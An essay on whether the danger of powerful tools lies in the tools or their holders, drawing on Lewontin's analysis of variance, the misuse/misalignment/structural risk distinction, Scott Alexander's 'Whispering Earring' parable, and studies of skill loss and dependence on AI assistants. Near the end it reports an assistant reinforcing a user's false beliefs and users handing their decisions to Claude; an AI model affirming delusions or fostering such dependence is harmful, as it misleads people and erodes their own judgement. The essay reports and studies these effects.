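# Is the danger of powerful tools in the technology or in the people who hold it?

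## The question and how to test it

Whether the danger of powerful tools lies in the tools or in the people who hold them is an old question in the philosophy of technology, and it also arises in criminal law, arms control and AI governance. People who ask it usually want to know what to restrict. If the tool is at fault, a government might ban it or order a new design, and if the person is at fault, it might license, train or punish. According to the neutrality thesis, tools carry no values of their own and good and bad lie only in their use, so the fault is the person's. The blogger Scott Alexander published a parable in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012) about an earring whose advice always improves on the wearer's own ideas. He later explained that he had meant to warn against becoming too powerful oneself, not against technology, and a reader replied that technology is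 how most people come by such power.

A car crash illustrates most of the difficulty in this question. A man drinks five pints, drives home and kills a cyclist. Nearly everyone blames the man. A campaigner for safer streets might add that if he had been riding a bicycle, he would mostly have hurt himself, and she would be right too.

A tool is anything made or found that lets someone do what they could not do unaided. This includes cars, weapons, AI systems and the magical objects of parables. The holder is the person or group that decides how to use the tool. In a car crash, the holder is the driver, though with a bus it might be the company that sets an impossible timetable as much as the driver.

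We should also distinguish personal power from power over others. Personal power is a person's ability to get what they want, whether or not that ability comes from a tool. Power over others is one kind of personal power, the ability to make other people comply through office, wealth or force. A car gives its owner a lot of personal power, since she can reach a hospital or a better job, but it gives her little power over others. A traffic officer has power over drivers, who stop when he raises his hand, even if he doesn't own a car.

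Arguments often start with one of these kinds of power and finish with the other. Someone observes that rulers with unchecked authority tend to behave badly, and concludes that a person with an excellent memory and excellent judgement would too. The observation was about power to make others comply, so it doesn't support the conclusion. The same mistake happens in reverse when a salesman praises cameras for giving people more control over their lives, but his customer is an employer who wants more control over the staff.

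### Four ways a tool can make its holder dangerous

In the simplest case, a tool enlarges the effect of something its holder already wants. A man in a rage who would have thrown a punch on foot can kill several people with a car. The car increases the harm he can do without strengthening his wish to hurt someone. The claim that tools work this way is called amplification.

A tool may also change what its holder wants. Someone who was content to walk buys a fast car, comes to enjoy overtaking, and a year later takes risks that would have appalled him before. The amplification view leaves this out because it assumes the holder's desires are fixed before he gets the tool.

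A tool can also do something its holder never wanted. If the brakes fail, or a navigation system sends a lorry down a lane too narrow for it, a driver with better intentions would have the same accident.

A tool can also free its holder from needing other people's consent. A company that wants to tip chemicals into a river at night needs lorry drivers, and one of them may refuse or call the police. Driverless lorries remove that obstacle. Grey and Segerie (2025) make a related point in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where they write that a single motivated person with help from AI could potentially accomplish what used to take teams of experts. They are referring to the skill and resources a team brings, but team members can also refuse to take part, and someone who can do the work without them doesn't need their agreement.

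### The substitution test

One way to find where a harm comes from is to change the holder but keep the tool, then change the tool but keep the holder, and see which change removes the harm. If a car's brakes fail, a different driver would crash too, but the same driver in a sound car would stop in time, so the fault is in the car. The result is nearly the opposite when a man is set on killing his brother. Without his car, he may well use a kitchen knife, whereas almost anyone else could own that car without harming the brother.

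A drunk driver who hits a cyclist is a harder case. The cyclist would have been safe if the driver had been sober, or had been riding a bicycle drunk instead of driving. Either change prevents the harm, so the test does not single out the man or the car.

The result also depends on the replacement. Replacing the drunk man with another drunk man doesn't reduce the danger, and replacing his car with a heavier one increases it. Whoever runs the test has to name the substitute and should choose one that could realistically have been there.

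A variant of the test, in which the holder keeps the ability but loses the tool, bears on Alexander's distinction between technology and becoming powerful oneself. If the drunk man could run at sixty miles an hour with the weight of a car behind him, he would still kill the cyclist, so in his case the ability does the damage and the car only supplies it. Brake failure is different, because a person who could run that fast and stop at will would have no brakes to fail.

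Statistics that attribute most crashes to drivers do not settle whether the danger lies in the driver or the car. In *Traffic Safety Facts 2015* (2015), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used a sample of 5,470 crashes that investigators had examined over two and a half years. It assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a failed or worn vehicle part in about 2 percent, and to slick roads, weather and similar conditions in another 2 percent. The critical reason is only the last event in the chain that led to the crash. According to Visual Expert, a site of commentary on human factors, NHTSA warned readers not to treat it as the cause or as an assignment of fault, but then told visitors to its own website that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. The website gave this as the reason to welcome automated vehicles. Changing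 the car makes sense if drivers are hard to improve, but that conclusion does not follow from the 94 percent figure alone.

### When "the main source" has no answer

Even if both the technology and the people who hold it matter, asking which matters more can be misleading. The geneticist Richard Lewontin examined the same problem in the debate over genes and environment, where some researchers used a trait's heritability to judge how much changing the environment could achieve.

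Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, separated two tasks that people confuse. The first is to find which of two alternative causes was at work. A doctor might ask, for example, whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene or from the usual range of genes and circumstances, and that question may well have an answer. The second is to divide a result among causes that produced it together, which he argued is impossible for an individual event. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

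Invented numbers make the trouble easier to see. Suppose that harm has a score, and that it depends on the holder and the tool like this:

| | Weak tool | Strong tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless holder | 0 | 2 |
| Ill-meaning holder | 1 | 100 |

The strong tool adds 2 if the holder is harmless and 99 if he means harm. Ill will adds 1 if the tool is weak and 98 if it is strong. How the total of 100 is divided therefore depends on which is counted first. Counting the tool first gives it 2 and leaves 98 for the holder. Counting the ill will first gives the holder 1 and leaves 99 for the tool. The average over the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is 50.5 for the tool and 49.5 for the holder.

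Those two figures add up to 100, but they are little help in deciding what to change. Weakening the tool cuts the harm from 100 to 1, and replacing the holder cuts it from 100 to 2. These reductions of 99 and 98 cannot be shares of the same 100, because they add up to 197. The strong tool alone produces 2 points of harm, and the ill-meaning holder alone produces 1. The other 97 appear only when the two are combined, and any rule for dividing them between tool and holder is an accounting convention.

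If the last score had been 3 instead of 100, the tool would add 2 no matter who held it, and ill will would add 1 no matter what the tool was. We could then say how much each contributed, as with the two bricklayers. Lewontin allowed for this case, which he called additivity, but complained that researchers often assume it without evidence.

Researchers usually get around this difficulty with statistics. They estimate how much of the variation across a population is associated with each factor, rather than dividing a single event between the factors. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which combinations of factors the population contains. Even when a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that all its variation is associated with genes, a simple change in the environment may still transform it, as treatments for inborn disorders of metabolism show.

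The same thing happens with the harm scores. In a town of a hundred people who all have the strong tool, one of them ill-meaning, the total harm is 298. Because everyone has the same tool, the statistics attribute all the variation in harm to the holders. But replacing the ill-meaning resident lowers the total only to 200, while giving everyone the weak tool lowers it to 1. In another town, all hundred people are ill-meaning and only one has the strong tool. The total is 199, and the statistics attribute all the variation to the tool, but taking that tool away lowers the total only to 100, while making the residents harmless lowers it to 2. In both towns, removing the factor that accounts for the variation reduces harm less than removing the other factor.

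Lewontin advised studying the table itself, which shows the outcome for each combination of causes and which geneticists call the norm of reaction. Comparisons across a population can still be useful. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, grants that one factor may account for more of the variation than another, even though it makes no sense to favour either in a single case. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly distinguish effects from factors that someone could measure. The same objection applies to the table above, since nobody can measure ill will. In real cases people have to guess the four scores, often after seeing only one or two of the combinations.

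### Misuse, misalignment and structure

Researchers on AI risk distinguish misuse, in which someone intentionally causes harm with the help of a tool, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not want. Misuse corresponds fairly well to the ill-meaning driver, and misalignment to the failing brakes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that a similar division, between misuse and accidents, leaves out a great deal. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system misbehaving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation shapes technology in turn. In its pure form, structural risk is harm that comes from competition, incentives or institutions,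 when no holder means harm and no tool is faulty.

Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which on one reading helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as intended, and different generals would have faced the same timetables.

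Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. This case is less purely structural than the railways, because particular people made a dangerous choice. The structural claim is that other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice. That is plausible, but one crash cannot establish it.

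Under the substitution test, a harm is structural when replacing any one holder or any one tool leaves the harm roughly unchanged. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines structural risks in almost this way. It sorts harms by the kind of remedy that might work, and adds a separate category for mistakes, where an AI system does damage without knowing that it will. Its definition of misuse is narrower than the one above because it covers only users who act against the developer's intent. It would therefore exclude a developer who deliberately used its own system to cause harm.

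These headings can overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. In a comment under the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that the word "structural" suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. This is a drawback because a company whose engineers had disabled a brake could use the word to avoid blame.

### What is easier to change

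If a harm needs both the technology and the people who hold it, neither may be the main source, but someone still has to decide what to do. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that people in practical fields pick out causes for this purpose. *How norms make causes* (Kronfeldner, 2014) retells his example of a car that stops on a hill because a cable has come loose. The hill is also a cause, since the car would need less power on the flat, but the driver names the cable because he can fix it and cannot flatten the hill. Collingwood calls the cause "the thing that I can put right", so people with different abilities will name different causes.

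The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré replied that people often call something a cause when they have no control over it. On their account, people pick out whatever was abnormal. When a barn burns down, they blame the match and not the oxygen. Kronfeldner thinks the choice of cause often depends more on what people are willing to change than on what they are able to change. She draws on historians of medicine who describe how, during the 1980s, talk about the causes of cancer began to shift from industrial emissions towards individuals and their habits, partly because emissions had become so much a part of modern life that removing them seemed impractical. If she is right, whether someone blames the driver or the car may depend on what they are prepared to give up.

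The remaining practical question is whether the tool or the holder is easier to change, and how much each change would reduce the harm. The invented scores leave out the good a powerful tool does. A town that gave up its cars, for example, would lose its ambulances. The weakness of changing the holders is that it has to work on nearly all of them, including those who hide what they intend. Governments have tried to change both drivers, through driving tests and drink-driving laws, and cars, through better brakes. Some have also ordered convicted drunk drivers to fit a lock that tests their breath before the engine will start, a change to the car that matters only when the driver has been drinking.

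## The Whispering Earring, a parable about perfect advice

Scott Alexander's parable is an unusual test case because the tool in it never fails and nobody in it means any harm. He posted it on his LiveJournal blog on 3 October 2012, and readers now know it as "The Whispering Earring". Alexander has said that he didn't mean to warn about technology, but many readers take the parable as a warning about technology, and lately about AI. In April 2026, for example, the blog Super Punch (2026) reprinted a joke by a poster called QC, in which a tech company announces that it has at long last created the earring from the classic post "don't create the whispering earring".

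### The story

The earring is a small topaz tetrahedron on a thin gold wire. When a woman first puts it on, it whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If she ignores this, it never says so again, and from then on it advises her on every decision. Its advice is always better than what she would have come up with herself, though not always the best possible. It won't necessarily put her on a throne or help her end the world's miseries. The earring has no goal of its own and tells her whatever will make her happiest, even if that means doing her job badly and spending the rest of the day in bed.

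At first the earring speaks only about large decisions, such as whether to become a soldier. As it gets to know its wearer, it moves on to when she should go to bed and what she should eat for breakfast, and the breakfast is exactly what she wanted, though she hadn't known it. Then it switches to its own language, a rapid series of hisses and clicks that correspond to individual muscle movements. An instruction might be to contract the biceps about 35 percent of the way, or to pronounce the letter p. She finds the language alien at first, but it gradually makes sense, until her muscles respond to the clicks as automatically as she would jump at a shout behind her. The advice doesn't change form again after that. She usually ends up rich, with a large and happy family and a community that loves her.

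A chronicle in the story gives the histories of 274 wearers. In its records, no wearer regretted following the earring's advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so. A sage named Kadmi Rachumion confirms that the first advice is always to remove the earring. The priests who prepare the dead for burial eventually admit to him that the wearers' neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that people use for planning and reasoning, has wasted away, leaving mostly an overgrown lower brain of the kind that handles reflexes. Kadmi pierces his own ear, talks with the earring for two hours and takes it off. On his recommendation, the city locks it in the deepest part of its treasure vaults. The story closes with a commentator's remark that it is good we are so foolish, since otherwise our little freedom would be no use to us. He cites a holy book's rule against taking the shortest path between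 two points.

Everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed its first piece of advice, which was to take it off, so if the chronicle is right, all of them regretted doing so. The commenter indoordin0saur pointed this out in August 2025 on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in a discussion preserved on the mirror site frontpage. The commenter thought the happy ending was misleading, because by then the wearer has in effect died and the earring has taken her place. A less drastic reading is that she would have been happier without the earring, since it always tells her what will make her happiest and it first told her to take it off. On this reading, wearing it must take something from her that the later advice doesn't make up for, even though all of that advice improves on her own ideas. That could be the wasted neocortex, but Alexander apparently had something else in mind.

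### What Alexander said he meant

Alexander wrote a follow-up within four days. Its text here is second-hand, from a Hacker News user, CoopaTroopa, who quoted it in the 2025 discussion and linked to an archived copy of 7 October 2012. According to the quotation on frontpage, Alexander said the parable was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself", not the dangers of technology that wasn't "Truly Part Of You", and that he disliked that kind of dystopianism. The capitalised phrase comes from the title of an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it for knowledge that a person could work out again if she lost it.

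This is a surprising claim about the story, because people who worry about someone becoming too powerful usually worry about everyone else, and the wearer doesn't oppress anybody. The power has to be personal, and the harm has to fall on her. The sentences CoopaTroopa quoted don't explain how. The following argument is a reconstruction, and its closest support is the commentator's remark about foolishness and freedom.

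Suppose a woman has two job offers. She makes lists, asks her friends and loses sleep because she doesn't know which job she would like better. If she knew the answer as surely as she knows that seven pounds is more than five, she would take the better job, but she would hardly be deciding anything, any more than people decide to take seven pounds over five. If she were just as certain about whom to marry and what to say next, she would never have to make up her mind. Her actions would follow from what she wants and what the facts are. If making up her own mind was a large part of what made her life hers, she would lose that by becoming extremely good at getting what she wants.

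This argument doesn't depend on the earring, because a woman born with the same certainty would be in the same position. That would explain why Alexander could say he wasn't writing about technology. On this reading, the withered neocortex represents a faculty that no longer has a use.

In a comment under Scott Alexander's post, hentaikid describes a similar case from Larry Niven's science fiction. People who eat from the tree of life turn into Protectors, with bigger brains, armoured skin and fierce instincts to defend their children. Hentaikid observed that their high intelligence and strong drives left them with very little free will. A Protector with no children to protect sits down and dies. The tree starts the change, but afterwards the Protector thinks with its own brain and still has almost nothing to decide.

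The Protectors also show that the argument needs a second assumption. Their intelligence tells them how to serve their instincts, which never change or conflict, but ordinary people want several things at once. In the 2025 discussion on frontpage, a reader, tacitusarc, asked whether he was the person who loves cake or the one who wants to be in shape, and predicted that the earring would soon go insane trying to serve both. If he is right, perfect knowledge of consequences doesn't settle every choice. A woman could know exactly how the cake will taste and what it will do to her weight, and still have to decide which matters more to her. Alexander avoids this problem by stipulating that one option always makes the wearer happiest. But a wearer might reasonably care about something besides her own happiness, such as finishing a book that makes her miserable to write.

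So the reconstructed argument works for someone who is certain of every consequence and has a single fixed aim, but no such person exists. I don't think it follows that each improvement in judgement leaves real people with less to decide. A strong chess player, for example, immediately finds moves that a beginner would agonise over, but then agonises over harder ones.

### Whether the power or the earring does the harm

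Andrew Ducker was the reader who told Alexander in 2012 that most people get such power through technology. He quoted his old comment in the 2025 discussion on frontpage: "any parable that's about being too powerful is almost necessarily also about technology".

This seems right about how people get their power, and the word "almost" allows for the occasional prodigy, but the two warnings are still different. In a town where people get drunk only on beer, a warning against drunkenness is in practice a warning against beer, but only the warning against drunkenness would still apply if the town switched to wine. Likewise, if the wearer's trouble is that she has become too capable, a better-designed earring won't help her, and neither will any other tool that works as well. If the trouble is how this particular earring makes her capable, a different design might fix it.

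Another participant, ameliaquining, accepted Ducker's point but replied that worries about large language models "with anything like current capabilities" were of the kind Alexander had disclaimed, which are worries about relying on something that isn't part of you. The models have improved a lot since August 2025, but ameliaquining's distinction still holds. Every assistant sometimes gives wrong advice, and people who rely on one too heavily won't become so wise that they run out of hard choices.

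The commenter kazinator argued that Alexander's explanation doesn't fit his own story. According to kazinator, Alexander had admitted in the follow-up that the parable "didn't work", so his explanation must have described what the story was supposed to be about. Kazinator argued that a parable is about whatever its text consistently supports, and in this text the earring has a mind of its own. It produces the ideas, and the wearer's brain becomes unnecessary. Someone who made equally good choices with her own brain wouldn't waste away, because her brain would develop by doing such remarkable work.

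Letting the holder keep the ability without the tool removes the harm here, unlike in the case of the drunk driver, because kazinator's woman keeps her neocortex. Kazinator therefore has the stronger argument about the damage the priests found, and the fault for it lies in the earring.

The reconstructed argument still holds despite this, since it never depended on brain tissue. A healthy brain might calculate so well that it leaves its owner nothing to decide, but that is a much milder misfortune because she would understand what she was doing and why. If she minded having no open choices, she could think about that too. The wearer can't do either once the earring communicates in hisses and clicks.

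Alexander's first defence of the story also suggests that the earring is a separate agent. Under his post, the commenter celandine13 asked why it matters who is living such a successful life, as long as someone is. Alexander responded by asking whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that eats her brain, absorbs her goals, connects itself to her nervous system and then lives about the same life, only better. The worm is frightening largely because it is a different animal. He didn't think the horror was mainly a loss of consciousness. When another reader suggested that the earring turns people into philosophical zombies, who behave normally but experience nothing, he said he couldn't be certain this was wrong but wouldn't expect it.

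The wearer's character seems to make little difference. Nothing in the story suggests that the wiser or kinder of the 274 wearers in the chronicle fared better than the rest. The exception is Kadmi, who took the earring off after two hours. A commenter, gjm11, suggested wearing it for a day or two each week, and taking it off at once for a month if it ever recommends something without a plausible rationale. This might work for a person with enough resolve. She would also have to keep asking whether the advice makes sense, and so would keep using the judgment that the other wearers lost.

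Another commenter, pktechgirl, asked whether the earring helps its wearer grow or holds her back. She would consider wearing it if it taught her to choose better. But if it gave her something slightly better than her own ability while stopping that ability from improving, she could see why it told her to take it off. Alexander's earring gives instructions without explaining them, so it is hard to see how anyone would learn from it. On this point, at least, a different design would matter a great deal.

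ToValueFunfetti made a similar point on frontpage in 2025 by imagining someone doing a crossword while a voice whispers the letter for every square. The solver would finish faster and without mistakes, but people do crosswords because they want to solve them themselves. kybernetikos, who wasn't sure the story was horrifying at all, answered that the earring wouldn't solve the crossword for someone whose goal was to solve it herself. That is a good reply, and it has an implication kybernetikos didn't mention. If the wearer cared about making her own decisions, the earring would have to stay silent most of the time, and the simplest way to do that would be to tell her to take it off.

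I find naasking's answer the hardest to get around. People's goals depend on their values, which they form by trial and error, by finding out what they like and what they regret. An earring that prevents every regret also prevents this learning. Even if it serves the wearer's goals perfectly, those are either the goals she had when she put it on or whatever the earring has turned them into. At forty she may still be getting what she wanted at nineteen. Another user, joshkel, drew a related conclusion, that practice at choosing may be worth the occasional bad choice. Neither comment depends on the story's neurology, and neither applies to a woman who becomes a very good judge by herself, since she keeps making mistakes and learning from them along the way.

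### Glasses with a knob

If the separate adviser does the damage, a device without one should be harmless. The commenter ari_rahikkala imagined such a device the day after Scott Alexander published the story. He thought Alexander had spoiled the story by making the earring destroy people's brains, because anyone who hears about that will refuse to put it on. He meant his own version to be harder to refuse.

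His Consequence Glasses make things look, sound and taste as appealing as their consequences are good, without giving any advice. A swindler looks like a swindler, and salad tastes amazing. People who would make good partners for the wearer look beautiful, and anyone pitching her a bad career move has an annoying voice. A knob sets the strength from 0, ordinary perception, to 1, where the world becomes rather abstract because so much of what she perceives represents only consequences. At 0.1, the glasses only protect her from the tricks that work best on her, for instance by making video games that hook people with well-timed rewards seem slightly arbitrary.

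The wearer turns the knob herself and never feels that someone else is in charge. ari_rahikkala adds that everybody already wears glasses like these. Evolution tuned human tastes to what helped our ancestors reproduce, which is why sugar tastes so good. Why should anyone prefer that setting to one tuned for a happy life?

Kazinator's objection still partly applies to the glasses. Something other than the wearer has to work out that the man across the table would make a bad business partner before the glasses can make him look like one, so she is still getting advice, through what she sees instead of what she hears. She will also become dependent on the glasses, as ari_rahikkala concedes, and they will probably change her brain once she stops worrying about whether people are lying to her. But she still looks at the options and picks the one she likes, as people do without the glasses.

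I find little to object to at a low setting. Advertisers and game designers already work hard to make bad choices attractive, and glasses that cancel their work leave the wearer with more control over her life. The trouble grows with the setting, because she has no independent way to check it. ari_rahikkala worried that a person might have to try the glasses on in front of a mirror before deciding whether to wear them, and by then she would be judging them through their own lenses. The knob has the same problem, because a woman at 0.5 considers 0.6 through the glasses. If they rate 0.6 as good for her, it will look inviting even if they are wrong. She can get a second opinion by taking them off for a week, as long as she still trusts what she sees without them.

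The essayist Gwern's website carries another variant, *The Diamond Earrings*, in which the device offers no ideas of its own. A person takes a diamond from a pillar in the marketplace, puts it on and gives it an order. For one year the diamond makes his body carry out that order exactly, even if he longs for sleep or screams for rest. Athletes come back lean, scholars come back with arguments that nobody can refute, and soldiers earn honours, sometimes posthumously. When the year ends, the wearer collapses in tears and his friends carry him away.

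Here the goal and the plan are both the holder's own, and the harm is still terrible. I doubt that this supports Alexander, even though the wearer has acquired unlimited willpower and it has ruined his year. By the second week he wants to lie down and can't, so he has less personal power than before. The diamond has given his earlier self, who spoke the order, power over his later self, who has to live with it. Someone with a strong will of his own could keep going just as long, but he could also stop when he saw that the order had been foolish. With both earrings, the wearer can no longer change course. The whispering earring has caused the faculty he would need to wither, while the diamond leaves that faculty working perfectly but without any effect on what his body does.

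### Whether the earring continues the wearer

In 2026 two writers on the forum LessWrong returned to the story because AI assistants had begun to resemble the earring. One of them, Dentosal, had spent a couple of months using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as a diary and planner. In that time Dentosal had finished tasks put off for years, formed new habits, and lost interest in playing video games for eight hours a day. Spring always brought a burst of energy, so Dentosal wasn't sure how much credit Claude deserved. Dentosal let Claude comment on a choice between job offers but not make it, and thought having it write the post would be very wrong. It was unclear whether Claude worked like training wheels, which a rider eventually takes off, or whether the ability to get things done would weaken without use. One person's experience isn't enough to tell, and researchers have since tried to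 measure the effect in larger groups.

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"* (2026) questions the assumption that the earring destroys its wearer. In the story she keeps her family and apparently her tastes, and nobody reports that she has become a different person. Yet the part of her brain that supported her memory and personality has withered. The essay argues that either the story doesn't make sense or the earring now stores and runs what her neocortex used to. If the earring does this, it has moved her mind onto better hardware, and anyone who would accept having their own mind copied to a computer has no reason to be horrified. The essay draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On that view, the loss of tissue isn't fatal as long as her memories, intentions and character continue.

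He has answers to the obvious objections. The earring does end up moving the wearer's muscles for her, but nobody consciously works out how to move the tongue to pronounce a word, so people already delegate most of what they do to parts of themselves that they can't observe. He sees the earring's first advice as closer to informed consent than to the confession most readers take it for. The earring may know that many people would count the process as death, and so it warns them before it starts, whereas a device that wanted to trap its wearers would have lied.

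The essayist compares the earring to the jewels in Greg Egan's story "Learning to Be Me", as a commenter under Alexander's original post had done in 2012. Everyone in the story carries a jewel, a small device that learns to imitate the brain. When the imitation is good enough, surgeons remove the brain and the jewel takes over. The essayist points out that the story's horror comes from a case where the process goes wrong, and that it usually succeeds.

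Readers of the essay objected that the jewel and the earring do opposite things. The jewel passes its test if it chooses what the brain would have chosen. The earring's advice is by definition better than what the wearer would have chosen, so it departs from her own choice every time. A chess player who copies a computer's moves wins more games, but nobody would say that his style of play lives on in the computer. The objection would apply even to a living worm that made better decisions than its host, but not to a silicon jewel that passed the test, because it depends on what the device chooses rather than what it is made of.

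The essayist could reply by citing the stimulants he takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They lead him to act differently and better, and he still regards himself as fully himself when he takes them. Better decisions can still be one's own, so the objection as it stands is too strong. But he also says that he endorses the drugs' effect when he is off them. That is a real check, because he is then using his ordinary judgement. A wearer whose neocortex has gone can't take the earring off and think it over. Kadmi is the only person in the story whom we see remove it and give an opinion, and he wanted it at the bottom of a vault.

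It also isn't clear that her character survives, which Parfit's view would require. As the essayist notes, Alexander reports no change in the wearers' values, but he doesn't say they stayed the same either. The earring aims at happiness. If a shy, sardonic woman would be happier as a cheerful one, it will move her muscles accordingly, and her family may be delighted. The essayist allows for most of this. He writes that the rich and beloved figure at the end may be a perfect counterfeit, or that the chronicle may record no regrets because the wearers had no way to express them. One reader added that the wearers might gradually lose consciousness, with nothing in the earring to carry it on. The essayist claims only that the story doesn't prove the wearer is gone, and I think he is right.

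The disagreement affects where the fault lies, because once the earring controls each muscle, the woman no longer decides anything. If the essayist is right, she has moved into the earring, and it makes no sense to ask what she would be like without it. If his critics are right, the earring has replaced her as the holder. Either way, the substitution test works only at the beginning, while there is still a person who could take the earring off.

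The essayist agrees that today's AI systems are not the earring. They make mistakes, they may not be honest, and nobody knows whether they would preserve a person's values if she handed them most of her decisions. So he accepts that Dentosal may be right to be wary of Claude. Another reader of the essay raised a possibility absent from both Alexander's story and the replies to it. Because bad decisions often hurt other people, those people may demand that everyone use such an adviser, or at least everyone with a record of choosing badly. An insurer might require it of drivers, or a court might require it of parents. The warning that the earring gives each new wearer would then be useless, since she would not be free to take it off.

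## People who rely on AI assistants

Alexander's earring weakened its wearers by giving them good advice. AI assistants give much worse advice than the earring, but many people consult them every day, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tried to measure how this affects the people who do.

Someone who relies on an assistant might lose a skill and do a task worse when the assistant is gone. She might lose judgement, which here means the ability to tell good advice from bad and to work out what matters to her. Or she might lose the wish to decide, and ask the assistant about things she could easily settle herself. A man who can't cross town without his phone has lost a skill, but he still chooses where to go. Only the loss of judgement and the loss of the wish to decide resemble what happened to the earring's wearers, but researchers have much better measurements of skill than of either.

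### Learning with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested programmers who were learning something new. According to a summary by Anthropic, they recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but didn't know the Python library Trio. Everyone had to write two small features with Trio, and one group, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would produce the correct code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the other group. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

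These engineers learned less of a new skill rather than losing one they already had. They took the quiz straight after the task, so we don't know whether they would have caught up later. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill programmers need to judge what an assistant writes for them.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also measured how readily people give up. In their first experiment, people did twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without help. Those who had used the AI solved 57 percent of the last three and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

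Part of that gap probably came from how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept weak participants of the kind dropped from the other group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71 percent against 77, and the gap in skipping, 10 percent against 7, was small enough to be due to chance.

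The pattern was similar in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. But in the fraction experiments, pay didn't depend on correct answers, and someone who gives up on a fraction problem in a study might still persist at something she cares about.

Other trials have found both harm and benefit to learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) discusses two. Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 people supervised tests and found that access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain lasted at least a week.

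Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. The trials that test people after they have used AI are small, and the AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't show what users can do without it.

### Doctors who already had the skill

It is more serious if people lose abilities they have practised for years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without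 the software.

The comparison covers 1,443 examinations, and a missed adenoma matters a great deal to the patient. But the comparison was not randomized. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing anyway.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which is less well tested than the share that found an adenoma. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after they lost it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates in the first and last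 periods were about the same. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were still using the software in some examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor used to seeing a box appear around each growth may search less carefully on days without the software, then search carefully again once it is gone for good. An earlier study they cite found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

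The Norwegian result is weaker than it looks. The software didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it, and the trial provides little evidence about doctors who do. And three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

### Handing over judgement

A doctor who misses a polyp still wants to find it and still decides what to do about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people handing over their judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't her own, or act against her values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate and summarise the conversations.

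Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the user might come away with a badly distorted picture of reality, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe cases in which users delegated moral judgements or actions to the AI were rarer, though each kind occurred more than once in ten thousand conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, the rate reached about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1 percent in those about software development.

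An assistant that agrees with a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him serves him badly, but reinforcing false beliefs is a different problem from the earring's. Cases where users delegate judgements and actions are closer to the parable. Some users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and whether to leave, and accepted its answer. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and came back for the next one. The summaries describe some of the most dependent users asking what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

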